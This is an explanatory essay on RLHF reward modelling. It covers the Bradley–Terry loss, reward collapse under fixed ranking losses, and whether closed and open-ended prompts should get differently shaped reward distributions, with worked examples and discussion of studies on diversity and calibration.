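# Designing preference losses that give different prompts different reward distributions

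## Reward models, ranking data and what a reward distribution is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response a model produces during training. The reward model learns to score responses from tens of thousands of human judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

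The judgements are usually rankings, in which a person orders several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Training has to turn each ranking into numerical scores, but a ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another. The same ranking could describe three responses of nearly equal quality, or one good response and two terrible ones. Much of the spacing between scores therefore comes from the loss function, the formula that training minimises.

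In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) argued that the spacing should depend on the prompt. "What is the capital city of New Zealand?" is a closed prompt whose responses are essentially right or wrong, so their scores should be either high or low. "Write a short story about your best friend" is an open-ended prompt with many acceptable responses, so their scores should cover a continuous range. They also showed that, with enough training, the usual kind of loss gives every prompt the same set of scores, which they called reward collapse.

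### From a ranking to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on these answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings, using about 33,000 training prompts. The reward model was a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, was replaced by one that outputs a single number.

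In the final stage, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer without a human looking at it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A language model in this role is called a policy. For every prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y.

Training used the same loss for every type of prompt. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts and brainstorming 11.2%, while the rest included question answering, classification and extraction, where a response can be plainly wrong.

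RLHF is now one of several methods used on a language model after its initial training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups it with supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains where a response can be checked, such as mathematics. A checker can therefore replace the reward model on many closed prompts, so learned scores matter most where nobody can write a checker. Developers also use learned scores outside reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several responses or to filter training data.

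### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To fit scores to rankings, one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences. Nearly everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y to y' is then

P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

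Equal scores give y a 50% probability of winning. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in y's favour raise this to 73%, 88% and 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that y wins, so the unit of reward has a definite meaning. Doubling every score would change the predicted probability for any pair whose scores differ.

Human disagreement gives some idea of how large reward gaps are. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some pairs of responses are harder to judge than others, but if all were equally hard, that rate would mean each contractor picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6.

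Training chooses the network's weights so as to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For one comparison, in which the person preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the log-sigmoid loss. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, correctly describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, with a very large network supplying the rewards.

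A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 such comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. The comparisons overlap heavily because each response appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all of a prompt's pairs together in one training step. Training for a single pass is still the most common practice, according to Lambert in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book. Reward collapse, by contrast, happens when training continues for much longer.

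### What the loss leaves free

Suppose that someone adds 100 to the score of every response to the New Zealand question and leaves the scores for all other prompts alone. The loss does not change. More generally, let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r'(x, y_w) − r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) − r(x, y_l) − c(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

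The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r' fit any set of within-prompt comparisons equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

So if "Wellington" scores 4 and a story about a best friend scores 3, the loss gives no reason to think the first response is better. But the scores of trained reward models do carry some information about quality across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30% from a pool of responses to many prompts. They then estimated each prompt's mean score from separate responses, subtracted it, and selected again. The subtraction is a shift by c(x), so it left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. Yet the average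 human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six models, including the three trained on pairwise preferences.

So the offsets carry some information about quality even where the loss did not determine them, probably because the same weights score every prompt. But this does not make them very reliable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match each prompt's average rating as well, the models selected responses 0.18 points better than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs.

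The freedom to shift a prompt's scores doesn't affect the shape of their distribution. A shift moves all the scores up or down by the same amount, so two clumps of scores stay the same distance apart.

### The general ranking objective

The log-sigmoid is one choice among many. Number the responses to a prompt from best to worst and call their scores r_1, r_2, …, r_n. Song and colleagues consider training that maximises

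the sum, over all pairs with i < j, of U(r_i − r_j),

added up over the prompts in the dataset. U is any increasing function, which they call a utility function. With U(z) = log sigmoid(z) the sum is the Bradley–Terry objective again, with the sign reversed because one maximises a utility and minimises a loss. For three responses it has three terms: U(r_1 − r_2), U(r_2 − r_3) and U(r_1 − r_3).

Because U is increasing, a wider gap in the right direction always helps, so without a limit the scores could move apart forever. Song and colleagues therefore restrict the scores to the interval from 0 to 1. Within that interval, moving the second response's score away from the third's brings it closer to the first's, and the curvature of U determines how the scores are spaced. U does not depend on the prompt x, which is the weakness Song and colleagues set out to fix.

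Some ranking losses, such as the Plackett–Luce loss, do not have this form. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best of all the responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on) and multiplies their probabilities. With two responses it reduces to Bradley–Terry. A shift by c(x) also cancels in Plackett–Luce.

### What the policy does with the scores

A policy trained to maximise the score and nothing else would end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, multiplied by a coefficient β. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

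(average of r(x, y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best possible policy has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy π_opt and solve the formula for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituted into the objective, it leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so that is where the maximum lies. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from human preferences.

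Shifting every score for a prompt by c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the shift cancels again, but the gaps between scores still affect the policy. If the reference policy is equally likely to write two stories about a best friend and their scores differ by 2, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring story 7.4 times as often with β = 1 and about 55 times as often with β = 0.5. Both ratios depend on the size of the gap, but the human who ranked the stories may have said only that one was better.

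### Two spreads that share a name

"Distribution" has two meanings in this literature. The reward distribution of a prompt is the histogram of scores for many responses sampled for that prompt, each scored once. The rater distribution of a response is the histogram of scores that many people give that one response. Song and colleagues use "reward distribution" in the first sense. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which compares a model's output with several people's 0–4 ratings of the same response, uses nearly the same phrase in the second.

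An invented example makes the difference visible. Five people rate four responses to each prompt, from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Response | Five people's ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of New Zealand | "Wellington" | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| Capital of New Zealand | "Wellington", with a sentence on where it lies | 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.8 |
| Capital of New Zealand | "Auckland" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
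| Capital of New Zealand | "Canberra" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Story about a best friend | Sentimental, about a childhood friend | 5, 2, 4, 1, 5 | 3.4 |
| Story about a best friend | Comic, about a dog | 2, 5, 3, 5, 1 | 3.2 |
| Story about a best friend | Plain account of a school friendship | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 |
| Story about a best friend | Breaks off halfway | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 |

If we treat the means as a reward model's scores, the last column shows the reward distribution and each row shows a rater distribution. Either distribution can be wide while the other is narrow. The capital question has a wide reward distribution, with two clumps, but its raters almost agree on each answer. The sentimental story sharply divides its raters, but its mean is almost the same as the comic story's.

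Real ratings show something similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, 18,750 ratings in all. People often disagreed about a single response, while the average ratings of different responses to the same prompt were often close.

The two are easy to confuse partly because the Bradley–Terry model converts one into the other. In the table, three of five raters prefer the sentimental story to the comic one, and those three-to-two odds give a reward gap of about 0.4. All five prefer "Wellington" to "Auckland", so the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart, and no finite gap is large enough. The more evenly raters split between two responses, the closer the responses' rewards are. But this conversion needs several people's verdicts on the same pair, and a single ranking contains only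 one.

Researchers have also measured reward distributions directly. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems and found that the scores for each problem had two peaks. They suspect that Bradley–Terry training pulls responses into a preferred and a rejected cluster. Their histograms can't confirm this, because solutions to such problems are either right or wrong and would form two groups under any sensible score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of four varied prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low rewards, most strongly for the creative-writing prompt (a skewness of −0.75, against −0.22 for the most symmetrical). Four prompts is a small sample, but a working reward model evidently need not produce the same shape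 of distribution for every prompt.

A reward distribution also depends on who or what wrote the responses. A good language model today will answer "Wellington" almost every time, so its scores on the New Zealand question would form one hump. The second hump appears only if the sample includes wrong answers.

Song and colleagues proposed letting U vary with the prompt. But a formula chosen to give the reward distribution a certain shape may not reflect a fact about the responses or the people who judged them. Forecasters have a test of this kind in proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Can a loss make the shape of the reward distribution depend on the prompt, and can anyone justify that loss as recovering something true?

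## Should open-ended and closed prompts get differently shaped rewards?

We can determine mathematically whether a loss can produce a particular reward distribution, but the right distribution depends on what the rewards are for. Song and colleagues spend much less time on this question than on the mathematics. They make their case in a few paragraphs near the start of the paper, and the prompt-dependent losses they propose rest on it.

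### The argument and what it assumes

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A ranking records which response is better but not how much better.
2. Responses to a closed prompt, such as "is chicken a dinosaur", are right or wrong, so their rewards should sit near two values.
3. Responses to an open-ended prompt, such as "what is the best cuisine in the world", depend on the user's background and can be good to different degrees. Their rewards should cover a continuous range, which also encourages the policy to vary its responses.
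4. A reward model that gives both kinds of prompt the same rewards can't help a language model learn when to be uncertain, so the policy ends up miscalibrated. (A model is calibrated if, say, the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.)

Rankings by definition leave out the size of a preference, and Song and colleagues prove that reward collapse occurs. But the paper's claims about what the rewards should look like are assumptions, which it illustrates with examples without measuring how people would score responses to either kind of prompt. In the experiment that compared the two kinds, the "true" reward was the number of words in the response, and the researchers labelled each question open-ended or closed at random. This is a reasonable way to test whether a loss can produce two reward shapes, but it can't show which shape a real prompt needs.

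The link to calibration is weaker still. In a footnote, Song and colleagues write that they "suspect" reward collapse contributes to GPT-4's poor calibration after RLHF and to mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to repeat the same few responses. They did not train a policy, and they left the effect on a model's uncertainty to future work.

For closed prompts, there is some reason to think that two-valued rewards would make calibration worse. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%, and is perfectly calibrated, so that on questions like this the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. Equal scores for the two answers would leave these probabilities unchanged. But suppose a reward model scores the likelier answer 1 and the other 0. With β = 0.1, the policy formula from the previous section multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and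 the trained policy gives the likelier answer a probability of 99.998%. This is fine if the higher score always goes to the correct answer. But if the reward model just favours whichever answer was likelier, the trained policy gives near-certain probability to answers that are still right only 70% of the time.

"Open-ended" can also mean either that people disagree about which response is best or that some responses are better than others by degrees. Only the second is a reason for wide rewards. If people from different backgrounds split evenly between Thai and Italian food as the best cuisine, the rater distribution is wide, but the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal rewards, so this kind of disagreement is a reason for narrow rewards.

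### Some hard cases

Song and colleagues list "prove the Pythagorean theorem" as a closed prompt, but a teacher would give different marks to a proof that covers only isosceles triangles, one that skips a step most readers could fill in, and one that implicitly assumes the theorem. The usual practice with verifiable rewards is to give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A developer can do the same here by counting only complete proofs, but the prompt alone doesn't determine that choice.

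Allowing intermediate marks does not guarantee a spread of rewards either. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, used a language model to mark each criterion of an open-ended task as 0, 0.5 or 1, and roughly half of the scores were about 1. When the judge instead compared each report with one written by a teacher model, it marked nearly all of them as losses. Since both methods scored the same sort of open-ended task, these results suggest that the shape of the reward distribution depends on the scorer at least as much as on the prompt.

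Prompts that mix closed and open-ended parts are harder. Song and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of New Zealand and some interesting stories about it. For such prompts they recommend the log-sigmoid utility, because it puts some rewards at 0, some at 1 and the rest in between, like a blend of the closed and open-ended shapes. A response that names Auckland should probably score badly however good its stories are, while responses that name Wellington should be scored on the quality of their stories. Those scores would form a clump at the bottom and a range above it. The log-sigmoid utility also puts a clump at the top, which would mean that many responses tie for best even though some tell better stories than others.

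Scoring the parts of a prompt separately may be easier than picking one reward shape for the whole prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a list of requirements specific to the prompt, an overall quality score, and code that checks hard constraints such as length limits. The shape then follows from how the responses do on each part.

A closed prompt can also have many right answers. Suppose seven of eight responses to "Name a color of the rainbow" are correct and the eighth is "brown". The rewards should take two values, as Song and colleagues would expect, but seven should be high and one low. Their losses can't produce this split because these losses place as many rewards near the top as near the bottom.

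A strict ranking also forces an order on the seven right answers, which makes the reward model somewhat less accurate. In a simulation, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) generated preferences from a known reward, picked a random winner for each tied pair, and trained two reward models on this data. The model whose loss allowed for ties recovered the known preferences more accurately than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its advantage grew as ties became more common.

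The rainbow question comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models that includes 102 prompts with several correct answers. To do well on these, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right ones. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67 and 91 out of 100, and a large Bradley–Terry model they trained scored 88. Ordinary training, stopped after an epoch or two, can therefore get fairly close to "seven high, one low" without anyone labelling the prompt as closed.

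Finally, for some prompts, all reasonable answers are equally good. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories, one of which is random generation, such as rolling a make-believe six-sided die. All six numbers are equally correct, so any gap between their rewards biases the roll. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 makes the number with the higher reward 2.7 times as likely as the other.

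Jain and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from verifiable to non-verifiable. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many verifiable answers, while "Design a room for comfort & minimal energy consumption" is partly verifiable. Task categories also differ in which variations between responses matter to a user, and people seem to have a shared sense of this. In a small study, 22 annotators judged whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half used the categories' definitions and half did not, but the two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90. Individual annotators agreed least on creative writing, where 74% of their labels matched.

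These cases suggest considering both how many good answers a prompt has and how much its answers differ in quality. The die prompt has six equally good answers, while a request for a proof may have few good answers and many degrees of failure. A single scale from closed to open-ended combines these two properties.

### How much variety each shape leaves

Song and colleagues write that rewards for open-ended prompts should not be either low or high, "to encourage diverse responses". One can check this claim using the policy formula.

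Suppose that the reference policy is equally likely to give any of a very large number of responses, and that their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The optimal policy gives a response with reward r a probability proportional to e^(r/β). To find the share of the policy that goes to the best fraction q of responses, integrate this weight from 1 − q to 1 and divide by its integral from 0 to 1:

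share = (1 − e^(−q/β)) / (1 − e^(−1/β)).

For the best tenth of responses (q = 0.1) and β = 0.1, this is (1 − e^(−1))/(1 − e^(−10)), or about 63%. The worse half of the responses gets less than 1%. If all the rewards are equal, the best tenth gets only 10%, because the policy doesn't change.

The same calculation works for other shapes. The last column of the table measures variety by entropy. It gives the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy as the trained policy, as a percentage of the reference policy's number.

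| Rewards for one prompt (β = 0.1) | Policy's share on the best tenth | Variety left |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 100% |
| Evenly spread over a range of 0.1 | 15% | 96% |
| Seven in eight at 1, the rest at 0 | 11% | 88% |
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 63% | 27% |

Song and colleagues recommend evenly spread rewards for open-ended prompts and two-valued rewards for closed ones, but the even spread leaves about half as much variety as the two-valued shape. Two-valued rewards score all responses in the top group equally, so the policy keeps all of them, while evenly spread rewards always favour the best response over the second best.

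The reward distribution should be narrow if "open-ended" means that a prompt has many good answers, and wide if it means that the answers vary in quality by degrees. Many prompts have both properties, and for those a developer has to trade quality against variety.

The sharpness of this trade-off depends on the ratio of the reward gaps to β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of β = 0.001, which it describes as commonly used. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as another that the reference policy rated equally probable. With a penalty this weak, almost any difference in reward will leave the policy with very little variety.

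Equal rewards aren't enough either, since they only preserve the variety the reference policy already had. If the reference policy gives one of two equally rewarded responses 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. Reference policies can be very repetitive. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the responses fell into two clusters, one built around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

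Suppose a reference policy writes the river metaphor 15 times as often as the weaver. With β = 0.1, the weaver's reward must be 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, higher to make the two equally likely, even if readers like both equally. GX-Chen and colleagues propose this kind of adjustment for every response above a quality threshold. The rewards that produce the most variety are then unequal and depend on the reference policy, so no label on the prompt could determine them.

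All of this concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy experiment with three equally rewarded correct answers and a starting policy that gave each about the same probability. In all five runs, the policy collapsed onto one answer at random. Random sampling produces one answer slightly more often, training reinforces it slightly more, and the difference grows.

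A strong KL penalty can limit this loss of diversity, though it sometimes severely hurts performance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty with β = 0.3 preserved nearly all of a small model's initial diversity on one planning task. On a mathematics task, the model trained with the same penalty had a 21% chance of solving a problem within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replayed the model's earlier correct solutions.

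### In defence of wide rewards

Song and colleagues could reply that variety isn't the only aim. Someone who asks for a story wants a good one, and stories differ in quality. If every story earned the same reward, reinforcement learning would have no signal to learn from, and the model would keep writing dull and unfinished stories along with the better ones.

They could also point out that the realistic alternative to an even spread is often worse than equal rewards. A fixed loss that gives every prompt two clumps of rewards does so for open-ended prompts too. If eight stories are ranked from best to worst, the fourth then scores 1 and the fifth scores 0. With β = 0.1, the policy favours the fourth by 22,000 to 1, though the two may be nearly as good as each other. With evenly spaced rewards, the gap is 1/7 and the policy favours the fourth by about 4 to 1. On this reading, the advice to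 avoid extreme rewards is sound, because it means avoiding an arbitrary jump in reward in the middle of the ranking.

The comparison in the table also reverses when the penalty is stronger. Once β exceeds roughly 0.2, the even spread leaves more variety than the half-and-half split (96% versus 89% at β = 1). So the claim about diversity is right for some settings, but the paper doesn't specify which.

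This reply is partly convincing. The shape of the rewards should depend on the prompt, and a sharp drop in reward between two similar stories is hard to defend. But the specific rule (two values for closed prompts, an even spread for open-ended ones) doesn't follow. In Song and colleagues' set-up, the best response always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, because moving either score to the end of the interval widens every gap that involves it. Practitioners can get other shapes by choosing a different utility function, but that alone can't produce the narrow range of rewards that the die example requires.

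The two kinds of prompt are also hard to tell apart in practice. Song and colleagues suggest having annotators or a language model rate how open-ended a prompt is on a scale from −1 to 1. They also suggest measuring the diversity of a model's responses and labelling the prompt as closed if there is little, but this would probably mislabel many open-ended prompts. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from one model to each of 100 open-ended queries, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8 for 79% of the queries, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random from the whole pool. "Write a metaphor about time" could therefore easily be labelled as closed, and training would then give its responses two-valued rewards because the model was already repetitive.

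### What people ask, and how they judge the answers

Open-ended prompts are common enough for the question to matter. Jiang and colleagues built their dataset, Infinity-Chat, from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They took 37,426 short English queries addressed to GPT-4 models and had GPT-4o classify them by whether they allowed one valid response or several, rewriting ambiguous queries for clarity. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, so about three in four were open-ended.

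Of the open-ended queries, 58% asked for creative content, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 23% for analysis or interpretation (a query could belong to several categories). An explanation of inflation can take many forms, but it can also be wrong. Many queries that a classifier labels open-ended would therefore need some of the treatment that Song and colleagues reserve for closed prompts.

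Besides the ratings of single responses described in the previous section, Jiang and colleagues collected 12,500 comparisons of pairs of responses. They used ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 people compared each pair and recorded whether their preference was strong or weak. They then computed the Shannon entropy of each pair's labels, which is zero if all 25 people choose the same option and highest if they spread evenly over the options. Most pairs had entropy towards the high end, and some had labels that were close to evenly spread.

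High entropy is expected if many answers are about equally good, so it supports narrow rewards for at least some open-ended prompts. It doesn't show that all the responses to a prompt are equally good. Language models wrote these responses, and they rarely break off a story halfway. A pool with more failures would have a wider spread of quality. All 50 prompts were open-ended, so the data can't show whether people's ratings of closed prompts form two clumps.

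Jiang and colleagues also compared the human ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. Across all responses, the models' scores correlated somewhat with the average human rating. The correlation was much weaker among responses that people rated similarly and among those on which people disagreed most. The same happened with language models used as judges. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated when several different answers are about equally good.

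The drop in correlation is real, but part of it would occur with almost any scorer, because removing the very good and very bad responses leaves less variation to predict, and the same amount of noise in the scores then produces a lower correlation. Correlation also ignores scale. A reward model could give two equally good stories scores that differ by 0.01 or by 5, and the correlation could be the same, though the effect on the policy would be very different. The test in *RewardBench 2* is better suited to this question because it compares the spread among right answers with the gap to the wrong ones, but its prompts have a definite set of right answers.

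Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained the same small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different prompts and rewards. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without access to the known answer. For mathematics, the verifier gave exactly 1 or 0, the shape that Song and colleagues want for closed prompts.

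Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, and win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model judges responses to open-ended requests.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
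| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

On MATH500, the two-valued reward had almost no advantage over the reward model. It did a little better on harder competition problems (14.3% against 12.5% on AIME, a US competition), but the reward model did better on those problems when Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model twice the size. These differences are small and could be noise. So a policy can improve on closed prompts without two-valued rewards, and the reward model did about as well as the verifier even though the verifier knew the answers.

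The web questions have checkable answers, so they count as closed. Yet replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points and changed the mathematics scores very little. This is probably because two responses with the same correct answer can differ in how well they explain it, but the verifier gives both a score of 1. If so, some closed prompts should also get graded rewards.

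For open-ended conversation, the best results required both a reward model and open-ended prompts. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower win rates but still put chat training with the reward model well ahead of both verifier runs. These results don't isolate the effect of reward shape, because a verifier can't score chat responses and the study included no run with the reward model's chat scores rounded to 0 or 1.

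One of the mixed runs comes close to a trial of prompt-dependent rewards. Yin and colleagues trained on half mathematics and half chat, using the verifier's 1 or 0 for the mathematics and the reward model's graded scores for the chat. In the comparison run, the same reward model scored both halves. The prompt-dependent version did better on MATH500 (81.0% against 78.6%) but worse on AlpacaEval (46.5% against 54.0%). The two were level on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended responses.

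The result is mixed, and the cause of the AlpacaEval loss is uncertain. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's chat scores by 20 in the prompt-dependent run only, to bring the two rewards onto a similar scale. This may have weakened the chat half of the training. They also used no KL penalty, so the policy formula doesn't apply to these runs. They measured response quality but not variety or the policy's calibration, so the effect Song and colleagues care about most remains untested.

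## Why a fixed ranking loss gives every prompt the same rewards

Song and colleagues prove reward collapse for the general ranking objective, in which a utility function U scores the reward gap between each pair of ranked responses. Their short proof relies mostly on U not depending on the prompt.

### One problem, repeated for every prompt

Suppose the training set contains many prompts, each with n responses in strict order from best (1) to worst (n). Write r_i(x) for the score of the i-th best response to prompt x. With every score between 0 and 1, training maximises

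sum over prompts x of [ sum over pairs i < j of U(r_i(x) − r_j(x)) ].

We now assume the network is large enough to give each response in the training set any score, whatever scores the others get. Changing the scores for one prompt then does not affect the other prompts' brackets, so we can maximise each bracket separately. Each bracket contains only U and n unknown scores. The wording of the prompt and responses affects only the order in which the annotator ranked the responses, so the New Zealand question and the request for a story pose exactly the same problem.

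That problem has only one solution, so two prompts can't end up with different scores. This is because U is strictly concave, which means its graph bends downwards everywhere, so its value halfway between two different gaps is higher than the average of its values at those gaps. Suppose two lists of scores both reach the maximum but differ in at least one gap. Their average would do at least as well on every pair and strictly better on the pair where they differ, so it would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The two lists must therefore have the same gaps and can differ only by a constant added to every score. Since the best response always gets 1 and the worst 0, that constant is zero and the lists are identical.

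The solution is also symmetric. Replacing each score in it with 1 minus the score at the opposite rank changes only the order of the gaps, so the new list is also a solution. Since there is only one solution, the two lists must be the same. The losses therefore can't produce "seven high, one low" for the rainbow question.

### Four responses, worked through

This example uses four responses and U(z) = log sigmoid(4z). This is the ordinary log-sigmoid objective with scores restricted to an interval of length 4. The factor of 4 lets us rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. By symmetry, the scores are 1, a, 1 − a and 0, so only a is unknown.

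Raising the second response's score widens its lead over the third and fourth responses but narrows the first response's lead over it. At the maximum, the gain from the two wider gaps equals the loss from the narrower one:

U'(1 − a) = U'(2a − 1) + U'(a), where U'(z) = 4/(1 + e^(4z)).

With a = 0.697, the left side is 0.917 and the right side is 0.685 + 0.232 = 0.917, so the rewards are about 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.

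Suppose an annotator ranks four answers to a question about the capital of New Zealand, with "Wellington" first, "Wellington" plus a sentence on where it is second, "Auckland" third and "Canberra" last. The two correct answers are scored 0.30 apart, and the second is only 0.39 above "Auckland". Any four ranked stories about a best friend get the same four scores.

The table compares this solution with some other lists. The loss is the objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

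| Rewards, from best to worst response | Loss for one prompt |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.847 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 (evenly spaced) | 0.854 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.459 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.134 |

The third list would suit a prompt with two right answers and two wrong ones, but its loss is much higher because it ties two pairs that the annotator ranked. Even spacing gives a loss less than 1% higher than the best list's. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so it determines the exact spacing only once training gets very close to that minimum.

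### How close training has to come

Theorem 1 in the revised version of Song and colleagues' paper covers training that stops slightly short of the maximum. It requires U to be strongly concave, which means that its second derivative is at most −μ for some positive number μ. If the objective, added up over the whole dataset, is within

μnε²/2

of its maximum, then every prompt's rewards are within ε of the same list. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, after removing any shift.

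To derive the bound, let d_i be the i-th score minus its value in the best list. Each gap then changes by d_i − d_j, and strong concavity lowers that pair's contribution to the total by at least (μ/2)(d_i − d_j)², apart from a first-order term. The first-order terms can't raise the total, because the best list is already at the maximum. Summed over all pairs, (d_i − d_j)² equals n times the sum of (d_i − d̄)², where d̄ is the average difference. The shortfall is therefore at least μn/2 times the squared distance.

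For the four-response example, μ is about 0.28. To guarantee that every prompt is within 0.1 of the shared list, the total shortfall across the dataset can be at most 0.0057. With 128 prompts, the lowest possible total loss is about 108, so training would have to come within about 0.005% of it. The same inequality gives a weaker but more useful result for the typical prompt. If the average shortfall per prompt is 0.0057, or 0.7% of the loss, the root-mean-square distance from the shared list is at most 0.1, though a few prompts could still be much further away.

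### Where the assumptions matter

The theorem requires a complete ranking of each prompt's responses. Suppose an annotator compares the best of three responses with each of the others but never compares those two with each other. The solution then gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0, whereas a complete ranking gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Prompts with different comparisons missing can therefore get different rewards, even with the same U.

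Many reward models learn from only two responses per prompt, which Malik and colleagues call the canonical formulation. The theorem still holds, but it implies only that the preferred response gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. The reward distribution across many responses to one prompt then depends on how the network generalises.

Prompts get the same rewards only if they also have the same number of responses. With U as above, three responses get rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, while five get about 1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18 and 0. Ouyang's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so full collapse would produce several sets of rewards in that dataset. Which set a prompt got would depend on how many responses it had, not on its content.

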